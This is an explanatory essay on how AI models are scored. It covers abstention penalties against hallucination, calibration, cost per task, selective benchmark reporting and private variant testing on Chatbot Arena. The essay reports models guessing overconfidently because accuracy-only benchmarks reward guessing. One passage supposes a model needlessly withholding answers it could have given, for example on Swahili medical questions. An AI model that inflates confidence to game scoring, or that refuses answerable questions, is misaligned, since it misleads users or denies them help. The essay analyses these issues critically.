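*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep inventing facts partly because most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave none, including GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and the coding test SWE-bench. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

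They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and an abstention earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t leaves p − t, so answering pays only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 points for 75%, which is a misprint.)

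The table below applies these penalties to the invented pair. It gives the total score on 1,000 questions, with policy refusals earning zero.

| Penalty for an error | Old, answering as before | Old, abstaining below the threshold | New, answering as before | New, abstaining below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 700 | 760 | 760 |
| 1 (threshold 50%) | 450 | 468 | 620 | 620 |
| 3 (threshold 75%) | −50 | 280 | 340 | 368 |

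With a penalty of 3, the old model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question than by answering as it did. Abstaining on only its less confident answers raises its score by 330 points. The new model gains only 28, partly because it is overconfident. Its 200 answers at 80% confidence clear the threshold, but 60 of them are wrong, so they score 140 − 180 = −40. If its confidence in those answers had matched their 70% accuracy, it would have abstained on them and scored 408.

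In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the journal version of the preprint, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested how stating the scoring rule changes which methods look worthwhile. They gave four models the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. The method they tried was to have the model answer each question twice, compare its two answers and abstain if they were inconsistent.

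When the questions didn't state a scoring rule, the precaution cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but also lowered the model's accuracy from 71% to 61%. Accuracy also fell for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A developer that ranked methods by accuracy would have rejected the precaution, even though it removed two thirds of Gemini's errors.

When the questions stated the rule, the precaution improved all four models' scores at every penalty. The result at zero penalty is less impressive because any gain came from a second attempt. In that case, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

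Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy also rose from 37% on the plain questions to 46% when the questions stated that only correct answers earned credit, so its original score had partly measured how willing it was to guess. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so each would have done better by never answering. This is strong evidence that the models were overconfident, at least on questions as hard as SimpleQA's.

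The experiment shows that the scoring rule can determine whether a precaution looks like an improvement, but not the larger claim that developers would train different models if leaderboards changed their rules. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that abstains well when told the penalty for wrong answers may still guess when nobody mentions one.

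The errors originate when a model is trained to predict text, so better scoring would not remove their source. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a model trained this way will invent facts even if its training text contains no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. It also concludes that models can avoid inventing answers by abstaining.

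### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis's index of recall and hallucination already penalises errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the reference answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partially correct. The score is

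100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

This amounts to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%, although neither number appears in the instructions. The invented models would score 45 and 62, a gain of 17 points, compared with 6 for accuracy.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, so a model that answered 999 questions correctly and one incorrectly would have a rate of 100%. In the invented example, the old model's rate is 250/300, or 83%, and the new model's is 140/240, or 58%. Neither model ever admitted ignorance, and their rates are below 100% only on the assumption that the grader counts policy refusals as not attempted.

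At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, ahead of GPT-5, which had more right answers (39% against 36%) but guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer. A model that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth, but every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

Scores have since risen a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which launched in October 2026, has Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how the first and third models differ:

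| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with fallback | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, possibly with some help from its fallback model, but gives about four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. It would score higher than Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

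Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original, and that drop isn't a regression. The best accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience Index*, an earlier edition of the results, was 57%, from GPT-5.5. An easier test can't explain the increase to 68%. Memorisation of the published questions doesn't seem to explain it either, since the average score across 86 models was 0.2 points lower on public questions than on private ones.

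### Abstention by type of question

A single fixed penalty can still reward the wrong behaviour. Ravikumar applied penalties of 1 and 2 to published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. The models are long out of date, but the arithmetic is still instructive. Three of them appear below, with an imaginary model that never answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 2 |
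|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Never answers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet scores highest of the eight real models because it seldom answers, but the imaginary model that never answers scores higher still. A real model can beat it only if the share of its attempted answers that are correct exceeds the threshold. The highest share among the eight was 47%, by o1-preview. Ravikumar therefore wants leaderboards to publish scores for a range of penalties, so that readers can choose the penalty that matches how serious errors are for them.

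Developers should report the abstention rate alongside those scores, broken down by type of question. Ravikumar distinguishes questions that nobody in the model's position could answer from questions whose answer this model doesn't know. A model without a clock or a search tool can't know the current time in a village, so testers can safely mark an abstention as correct. When the model could have known the answer, testers can't easily tell whether it lacked the knowledge or was too cautious. Ravikumar suggests grouping such questions by subject or difficulty until someone solves that problem.

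An overall abstention rate can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose a model abstains on medical questions much more often in Swahili than in English. The caution may be justified if its Swahili answers are less accurate, but if they are just as accurate on questions of equal difficulty, the model is probably withholding answers it could have given. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs the abstention rate and the accuracy on attempted questions for each language.

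Ravikumar argues more broadly that models can't become fully reliable unless benchmarks stop giving zero for an abstention. The evidence includes AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of 20 datasets in which training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, though only two pairs of models were compared. Ravikumar concedes the main objection, that developers have already improved abstention through training without any change to the dominant benchmarks. The recent gains on AA-Omniscience don't settle the matter, because developers may have made them in response to the kind of scoring Ravikumar recommends.

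### Calibration figures in developers' documents

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report included calibration plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprint in the 2025 preprint. The plots compare the model's confidence in options A to D with how often it was right, before and after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Testing only the earlier version would therefore have produced a calibration figure that didn't apply to the released model.

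Humanity's Last Exam (2025) asked each model for a confidence along with its answer. Its main results table listed root-mean-square calibration error beside accuracy.

The system card for GPT-5.5 is less useful here because users can't tell from its count of overconfident answers how often the model is right when it states 90% confidence. Other developers' cards may give more information.

### Confidence and reliability in agents

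Poor calibration matters more in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent may issue a refund or delete a file before anyone reads its answer. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarised an early version of Rabanser and colleagues' study, with 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. It said that most agents could not distinguish the tasks they would complete correctly from those they would fail. The later conference version covers 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It uses twelve metrics:

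| Property | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

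The overall reliability score averages the first three properties. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate so that a good average can't hide rare but severe failures. They ran every task five times on the benchmarks GAIA, which tests general assistants, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

Reliability rose far less than accuracy over the two years, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed on one run at tasks they had completed on another, and many handled a broken tool better than a reworded instruction. Calibration was one of the exceptions and improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A recent agent's average confidence may therefore be about right even though its confidence on a given task is a poor guide to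 whether it will succeed.

The overall score measures predictability as one minus the Brier score, which has the weakness described above. The invented pair would rise from 0.836 to 0.877 on this measure, even though calibration and discrimination both got worse. This flaw tends to make reliability rise with accuracy, so it can't explain why reliability lagged behind accuracy. A more serious limitation is that the study used only two benchmarks, with one agent harness for each, and only 26 τ-bench tasks.

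The τ-bench set is so small because an earlier audit found errors in 24 of the original 50 tasks. An agent that completes a task correctly and states high confidence looks overconfident if it is marked wrong because of an error in the answer key. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, and calibration improved most.

A few answer-key errors can change a conclusion. According to the key, the new invented model was right on 552 of the 600 answers it gave with 95% confidence. If the key was wrong about 18 of the other 48, the model was right on 570, which is 95%. Ravikumar cites an audit of MMLU, a widely used exam, that found errors in about 6.5% of its questions. On a test with that many errors, a model that stated 95% confidence and was right 95% of the time could score about 89% and appear overconfident by six points.

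## Cost: what a score took to produce

The developer of the two invented models could truthfully advertise the new one as 20% cheaper, because each token costs 20% less. But the new model uses 3.125 times as many tokens per question, so the test run cost $250 instead of $100.

### From the price of a token to the cost of a correct answer

The cost of a task is the product of three numbers, and only the first is on the developer's price list:

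cost per task = price per token × tokens per attempt × attempts per task

The cost per correct answer is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks the model gets right. In the table, the old model's tokens have an assumed price of $10 per million.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $8 | −20% |
| Tokens per attempt | 10,000 | 31,250 | × 3.125 |
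| Attempts per question | 1 | 1 | None |
| Cost per question | $0.10 | $0.25 | × 2.5 |
| Share right | 70% | 76% | +6 points |
| Cost per correct answer | $0.14 | $0.33 | × 2.3 |

Someone who already uses the old model also needs to know what the improvement costs. The new model costs $150 more and gets 60 more questions right, so each additional correct answer costs $2.50, more than 17 times the old model's average cost per correct answer. A customer who would pay only $1 for another correct answer, and for whom wrong answers cost nothing, is better off with the old model. If each wrong answer costs $2 to fix, the new model's 110 fewer wrong answers save $220, more than the extra $150.

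Cost per correct answer alone is a poor way to rank models. A tiny model that got 100 of 1,000 questions right for $1 would cost one cent per correct answer, but hardly anyone would want it because its accuracy is only 10%.

A developer that publishes a score from repeated attempts beside the cost of a single attempt also makes its model look cheaper than it is. In the pass@k example, three attempts raise the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.936 but triple the cost, so the cost per solved item rises from 1.67 times the price of an attempt (1 / 0.6) to 3.2 times (3 / 0.936). If the tester can recognise a correct answer and stop there, the model needs only 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 attempts on average, and the cost per solved item returns to 1.67 times the price of an attempt.

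Providers charge separate prices for input tokens, output tokens and cache reads, which are input that the provider has recently processed and stored, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training agents for professional work, calculates cost per task from token counts and these three prices, counting reasoning tokens as output. It leaves out runs that crashed, although a customer would normally pay for those too. If one run in five crashed after using as many tokens as a completed run, the true cost of each completed run would be 25% higher.

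Claude Sonnet 5 had the same regular token prices as Sonnet 4.6, but The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* reports that an average task in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index cost $2.29 with Sonnet 5, up from about $1.20. Output tokens per task rose by only about 40%, which can't explain the whole increase. Sonnet 5 also ran about three times as many agent loops on two tests of office work. An agent processes its context again in each loop, so input tokens probably account for much of the rest.

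The same text can also take more tokens in a new model. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with Claude Opus 4.7, and it produced about 30% more tokens than the old one. The price per token didn't change, but The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* puts the cost per task 30 to 40% higher than with Opus 4.6.

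A model can use more tokens and still cost less. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, GPT-5.2 generated 130 million output tokens on the index and cost $2,304, while Opus 4.6 generated 58 million and cost $2,486.

The harness can account for most of the cost of evaluating an agent. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which an agent built a simple breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple's App Store. The task cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the other $975 was spent checking the status of Apple's review for ten days. The researchers estimate that changes to the harness could have cut the total by a factor of ten.

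### Score against spending

Customers can usually run the same model at several levels of reasoning effort. A model therefore has a curve of scores against spending, and a published score is one point on that curve. Suppose the tester reran both invented models with four different limits on spending:

| Spending per question | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 64% | 55% |
| $0.10 | 70% | 66% |
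| $0.25 | 73% | 76% |
| $0.50 | 74% | 81% |

The announced six-point gain comes from comparing the old model at $0.10 with the new one at $0.25. With both at $0.25, the gain is three points. With both at $0.10, the new model scores four points lower, perhaps because it reasons at length and reaches the spending limit before it answers. A tester who used only one budget could therefore find either model better, depending on the budget chosen.

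One model dominates another on a test if it scores at least as high, costs no more, and is better on at least one of the two. At the announced settings, neither invented model dominates the other, because the new one scores higher and the old one costs less. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto frontier.

The demand that agent evaluations account for cost goes back to Kapoor and colleagues, in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). They ran each agent five times on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and plotted average accuracy against average cost in dollars. They also drew straight lines between points on the frontier, because a customer can mix two agents by choosing one at random for each task. Sending half the invented questions to each model would give an expected score of 73% at $0.175 per question. A third model that scored 72% at that price would be a poor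 buy, even though neither of the other two alone beats it on both score and price.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) publishes cost and accuracy together for each combination of model and agent harness, and marks the combinations on the Pareto frontier. Its tables use the accuracy of the best run and that run's cost. This favours agents whose results vary widely, and a customer who runs an agent once can expect an average result rather than the best one, though the charts do show the range between the lowest and highest runs. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, also shows cost per task beside scores on its leaderboard.

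One setting of a model can even dominate another. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports results from Vals AI, which tested Opus 5 on programming tasks at five levels of effort. The score rose from 76.7% at "low" to 89.8% at "high", then fell to 88.4% at "max", which cost much more. The drop may be due to chance, but "high" would dominate "max" even if the scores were equal. Vals AI found that the highest levels tended to produce more complicated programs, which contained errors more often.

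The same article shows how the choice of setting affects comparisons between models. On the July 2026 index, Opus 5 scored 61 at $2.03 per task, Fable 5 scored 60 at $2.75, and Opus 4.8 scored 56 at $1.80. At its "high" and "xhigh" settings, Opus 5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 and cost less. A table with only the top setting would have made Opus 4.8 look like a reasonable choice for someone who wanted to save money.

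### Budgets in FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, fixes the budget in advance. It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models in *FrontierMath Erdős*. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the others solved none.

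The two solutions cost $218 and $247. Including failed attempts, Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost at about $10,000 per solution (68 attempts at $300 each, divided by two solutions). The four models that solved nothing have no cost per solution.

Epoch AI also let Astra make further attempts, with larger budgets and different agent setups:

| Conjecture | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
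|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Counting these, Astra solved five conjectures for more than $220,000 in total, an average of at least $44,000 each. Some of that money went on solving the same conjectures again, and 172 attempts on 56 others produced nothing. An announcement that Astra had settled an open conjecture for $47 would be true, but it would mislead readers about what the next one might cost.

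Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra found five solutions over several attempts, some with larger budgets. Its score remains 3% because the extra attempts didn't follow the benchmark's rules. The other models found no solutions, but they had only one attempt at $300 each, so a table comparing their zeros with Astra's five would not compare them under equal conditions.

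With a budget of $100, Astra could easily have scored zero like the others and lost its lead. Only two of its six solutions to conjecture 74, and none of its four to conjecture 126, came before spending reached that amount. This estimate is rough, because the agent can see how much money it has left and might work differently with less.

The $300 limit also depended on using the right prices. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when the test began, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt from its token counts and excluded a third solution because it had cost $405, which lowered the score from 4% to the published 3%. They couldn't undo the effect on how Astra worked. When Astra had really spent $300, its budget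 tool still showed about $140 available, and the model had paced its work accordingly.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by October 29, 2026, counting solutions from any source. Many of these solutions came from an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. Astra's 3% score is not an estimate of what AI could solve with unlimited money.

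### The claim that Claude Opus 5.5 costs 40% less

Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 22, 2026) states that the model "costs 40% less to run than Opus 5". The price per million tokens fell by only 20%, from $5 to $4 for input and from $25 to $20 for output. Anthropic also cut the price of cache reads by 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20, and says the model uses fewer tokens per task.

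How much each change saves depends on the work. If cache reads made up a share s of a customer's Opus 5 bill, the new prices alone would multiply the bill by

0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.4 × s = 0.8 − 0.4s.

| Share of the Opus 5 bill spent on cache reads | Saving from the new prices alone | Change in token use that gives a 40% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 25% fewer |
| 25% | 30% | 14% fewer |
| 50% | 40% | None |
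| 75% | 50% | 20% more |

Vonk (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5* that, according to Anthropic, cache reads make up most of the cost of coding and other agentic work. For that work, the new prices alone would save more than 40%, so the claimed saving could hold even if the model used somewhat more tokens. For work without caching, the model would have to use a quarter fewer tokens for the claim to hold.

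The claim therefore depends on a mix of tasks, which Anthropic's product page, *Claude Opus 5.5*, describes only as "typical workloads billed by token." The page calls the 40% an estimate, and Vonk adds that it applies at default settings. The page doesn't list the tasks or give the share of cache reads, so customers can't tell how closely their own work resembles the typical case.

Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) notes that Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default, whereas Opus 5 ran at high, and attributes most of the saving beyond 20% to this change. That may be true for work with little caching, but cheaper cache reads could produce the same saving for an agent. Customers who already ran Opus 5 at medium effort would probably save less than those who kept the default.

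At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 costs more to run than Opus 5. It used about 119,000 tokens per task, compared with 73,000 for Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis figures cited by Digital Matters. That is 63% more tokens at a 20% lower price per token, which makes the bill about 30% higher before any extra discount on cache reads. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists a cost of $5.98 per task at this setting and $8,708.20 for the whole index. Comparing the $5.98 with Opus 5's $2.03 from July would exaggerate the increase, because Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in the index.

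Most of the benchmark scores on Anthropic's product page were measured at maximum effort, but the 40% saving applies at the default, so a customer can't get both at the same setting. Opus 5.5 still seems to be better value than Opus 5. At medium effort, it matched Opus 5's score at maximum effort for a little over a fifth of the cost.

Savings may vary widely between customers. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes an early test in which Opus 5 used 2.5 times as many tokens as Opus 5.5 to audit and repair a large codebase. If both models used the same mix of token types, Opus 5.5 would cost at least 68% less. But Vonk notes that customers can no longer turn off reasoning in Opus 5.5. Those who used Opus 5 without reasoning for simple jobs now have to pay for reasoning tokens, and might save nothing.

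### Whether a fixed result is getting cheaper

Using data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. Over the same period, the price of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the models became larger and reasoned at greater length.

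If the first trend continued for the invented pair, a year from now some model would match the old model's 70% for one to two cents per question instead of ten. The second trend resembles the move from the old model to the new one. In a real case, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that a full run of the index cost $4,970 with Opus 4.8 and $9,940 with Fable 5, which scored 5.7% higher.

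Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a fixed benchmark score threefold per year, after setting aside cheaper hardware and competition. The price may also fall because newer models' training data included the test questions. In that case, the price of doing a customer's work would fall more slowly than the price of passing the test.

Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimated changes in the price of a completed task, adjusted for quality. None of its twelve estimates showed whether the price had risen or fallen. The study had too little information about token use to detect a trend, so its results aren't evidence that prices have stopped falling.

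Zhu calculated the price of a task from each model's posted price and the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. All the token counts dated from July or August 2026, but the study also applied them to earlier months, so 66% of the observations combined an older price with a later token count. If a developer's update had doubled a model's token use in the spring, the data would have shown the doubled figure from the start and no increase. Testing the decline would also have required per-task prices for 87 models, and only 14 of them had such prices available.

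*The Price of Progress* therefore has the better evidence on the cost of reaching a fixed result, though its data end in 2025. Without token counts from each model's release, it is harder to tell whether that cost kept falling through 2026.

### Developers' reasons for leaving cost out

One reasonable objection developers have to publishing a cost in dollars is that prices change. Sonnet 5 cost $2.29 per task in Artificial Analysis's first report and $1.53 in the July comparison, a fall of one third. Anthropic was discounting Sonnet 5's tokens by a third that summer, which probably explains most of the difference, although the figure for Opus 4.8 also fell slightly.

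A model may also have several prices at once. Opus 5.5's tokens cost half the standard rate in batch processing, where customers accept a delay, and twice the standard rate in fast mode. A run that costs $200 at the standard rate would therefore cost $100 in batch processing and $400 in fast mode.

The other objection is that a developer doesn't pay list price to test its own model. It pays for chips, electricity and staff, and may want to keep those costs secret from competitors. Before a release, it may not have set a list price.

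A developer can meet both objections by publishing the number of input tokens, cache reads and output tokens for each benchmark, including those from failed and discarded attempts. Readers can then apply whatever price they pay. If the developer of the invented pair reported 31.25 million tokens for the new model's run, anyone could calculate a cost of $250 at $8 per million tokens, or $125 if the price later halved. Epoch AI used the wrong price for Astra's budget but could correct the budget because it had kept the token counts.

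Publishing token counts would give away little, since customers who pay by the token can already measure how many a task uses. Developers also mention token use when it makes a model look good. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* includes the claim that the model topped Zapier's automation benchmark without using more tokens than earlier Claude models.

Different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a comparison between models needs the price as well as the token count. Token counts also leave out fees for outside tools and the time of anyone who helps. In the App Store test, people had to step in five times, mostly because of Apple's rules or a technical fault, and the $1,000 doesn't include their work.

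## How selective reporting distorts conclusions

The invented developer announced a six-point gain on one test. Suppose it had run fifteen tests on ten versions of the new model and published only the best result. The announcement would still be true, but readers would overestimate the model. This is selective reporting, which means choosing what to publish after seeing the results, so that the published results look better than the full set. The size of the distortion depends on the results the developer chose from and can often be calculated.

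### Choosing the benchmarks

Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one on fifteen benchmarks, and each measured change has a standard error of 2 points. Some of the changes will be positive by chance. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the mean of the six best results will on average be 0.92 standard errors above zero, so a table that reports only those six will show an average gain of about 1.8 points. In about 85% of cases, all six will be gains.

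Luck alone is unlikely to explain the hypothetical six-point gain. The gain had a standard error of 1.3 points, and if nothing had changed, the largest of fifteen such results would average only 2.3 points.

Selective reporting can also mislead when most of the reported gain is real. Suppose the model got better at some things and worse at others, so that its true changes on the fifteen benchmarks average zero with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best six would show an average gain of about 4.1 points, of which 3.3 would be real. Anyone who reran those six tests would roughly confirm the announcement, even though the model had not improved overall.

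OpenAI's 2024 announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, as Chan noted in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four, though the omission doesn't prove that it did. Under the same assumptions, choosing the best six of ten benchmarks has an effect of about 1.2 points, which is smaller than the effect of choosing six of fifteen, but the leading models were often less than 1.2 points apart. On the MMLU exam, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were 0.4 points apart when tested in the same way.

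### Choosing the variant

Developers usually finish training with several candidate versions of a model. If ten are equally good and the developer publishes the highest score, that score exceeds the model's true score by 1.54 standard errors on average, provided the errors are independent. For a model that scores 76% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.35 percentage points and the average excess is 2.1 points.

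The errors are rarely independent when all ten variants answer the same questions, because an easy set of questions raises all their scores. If the variants' errors had a correlation of about 0.55, as in the invented pair, the excess would be 1.4 points.

Developers who test several variants of a model can avoid publishing an inflated score by choosing the variant with one test and reporting its score on another. The luck that helped it score highest on the first test won't carry over to the second.

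### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute over variants concerns Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined records of about two million votes covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants under anonymous names and could keep the results private. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 over three months. The paper found no private models from academic laboratories.

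To see what a developer could gain from private testing, the team entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. The team also entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. That gap probably reflects some real difference in quality as well as luck.

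Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Their experience entering Cohere's models led to the study.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference in their ratings is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that is allowed to publish the higher of two noisy ratings benefits from that noise.

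The more important disagreement is about the size of the benefit, which LMArena estimates at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table shows the expected excess for equally good variants at two margins, the one from the Aya-Vision test and 10 points, which is typical of a model with around 4,000 votes.

| Variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess with a margin of ±21 | Excess with a margin of ±10 |
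|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 11 points |

LMArena's estimate is therefore plausible for models with several thousand votes, and the benefit is about twice as large for models with wide margins.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests much larger gains, but its figures are inconsistent. It gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena objects that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the ratings vary. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require the ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, six times the standard error in the Aya-Vision test. Variants that differed so much would differ mainly in quality, so the developer would be right to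 release the best one.

The variant selected for its high score is probably both better than average and lucky. If the variants' true ratings had a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the standard error, the top scorer of ten would appear to lead the average by 24 points, and half of that lead would be real.

LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as users cast new votes. But if the old votes still count, the bias shrinks only in proportion to their share of the total. An 11-point excess after 3,000 votes would fall to about 5.5 points after another 3,000.

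Private testing may also help developers by giving them conversations to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that this result is weak evidence about ratings from human voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge.

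In a separate case in April 2025, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard had been customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the public version and promised to tighten their rules.

The operators have since changed several rules:

- By September 2025, LMArena was marking the score of any model it had tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes had come in. Its first proposal had applied only to developers that tested more than ten variants at once.
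- By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, nobody could stop the test of a public model once it had begun. A developer that wanted an early listing had to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one it would release.
- The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keep these requirements. Developers can still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during its test.

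Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a public limit on variants, such as three per developer at a time, and to publish every private result. Arena did neither. Readers can see from the preliminary label that a score may be inflated, but they can't calculate by how much without knowing how many variants the developer tried.

### Choosing the harness

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two sets of scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of the run at each level of reasoning effort. The costs below are rounded to the nearest $100:

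| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

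In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. With the adapter, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

Both scores are accurate. The 99.9% is more useful to a customer whose software uses OpenAI's features, while the 62.7% is more useful for comparing developers, because ARC Prize tests every model with the same standard harness.

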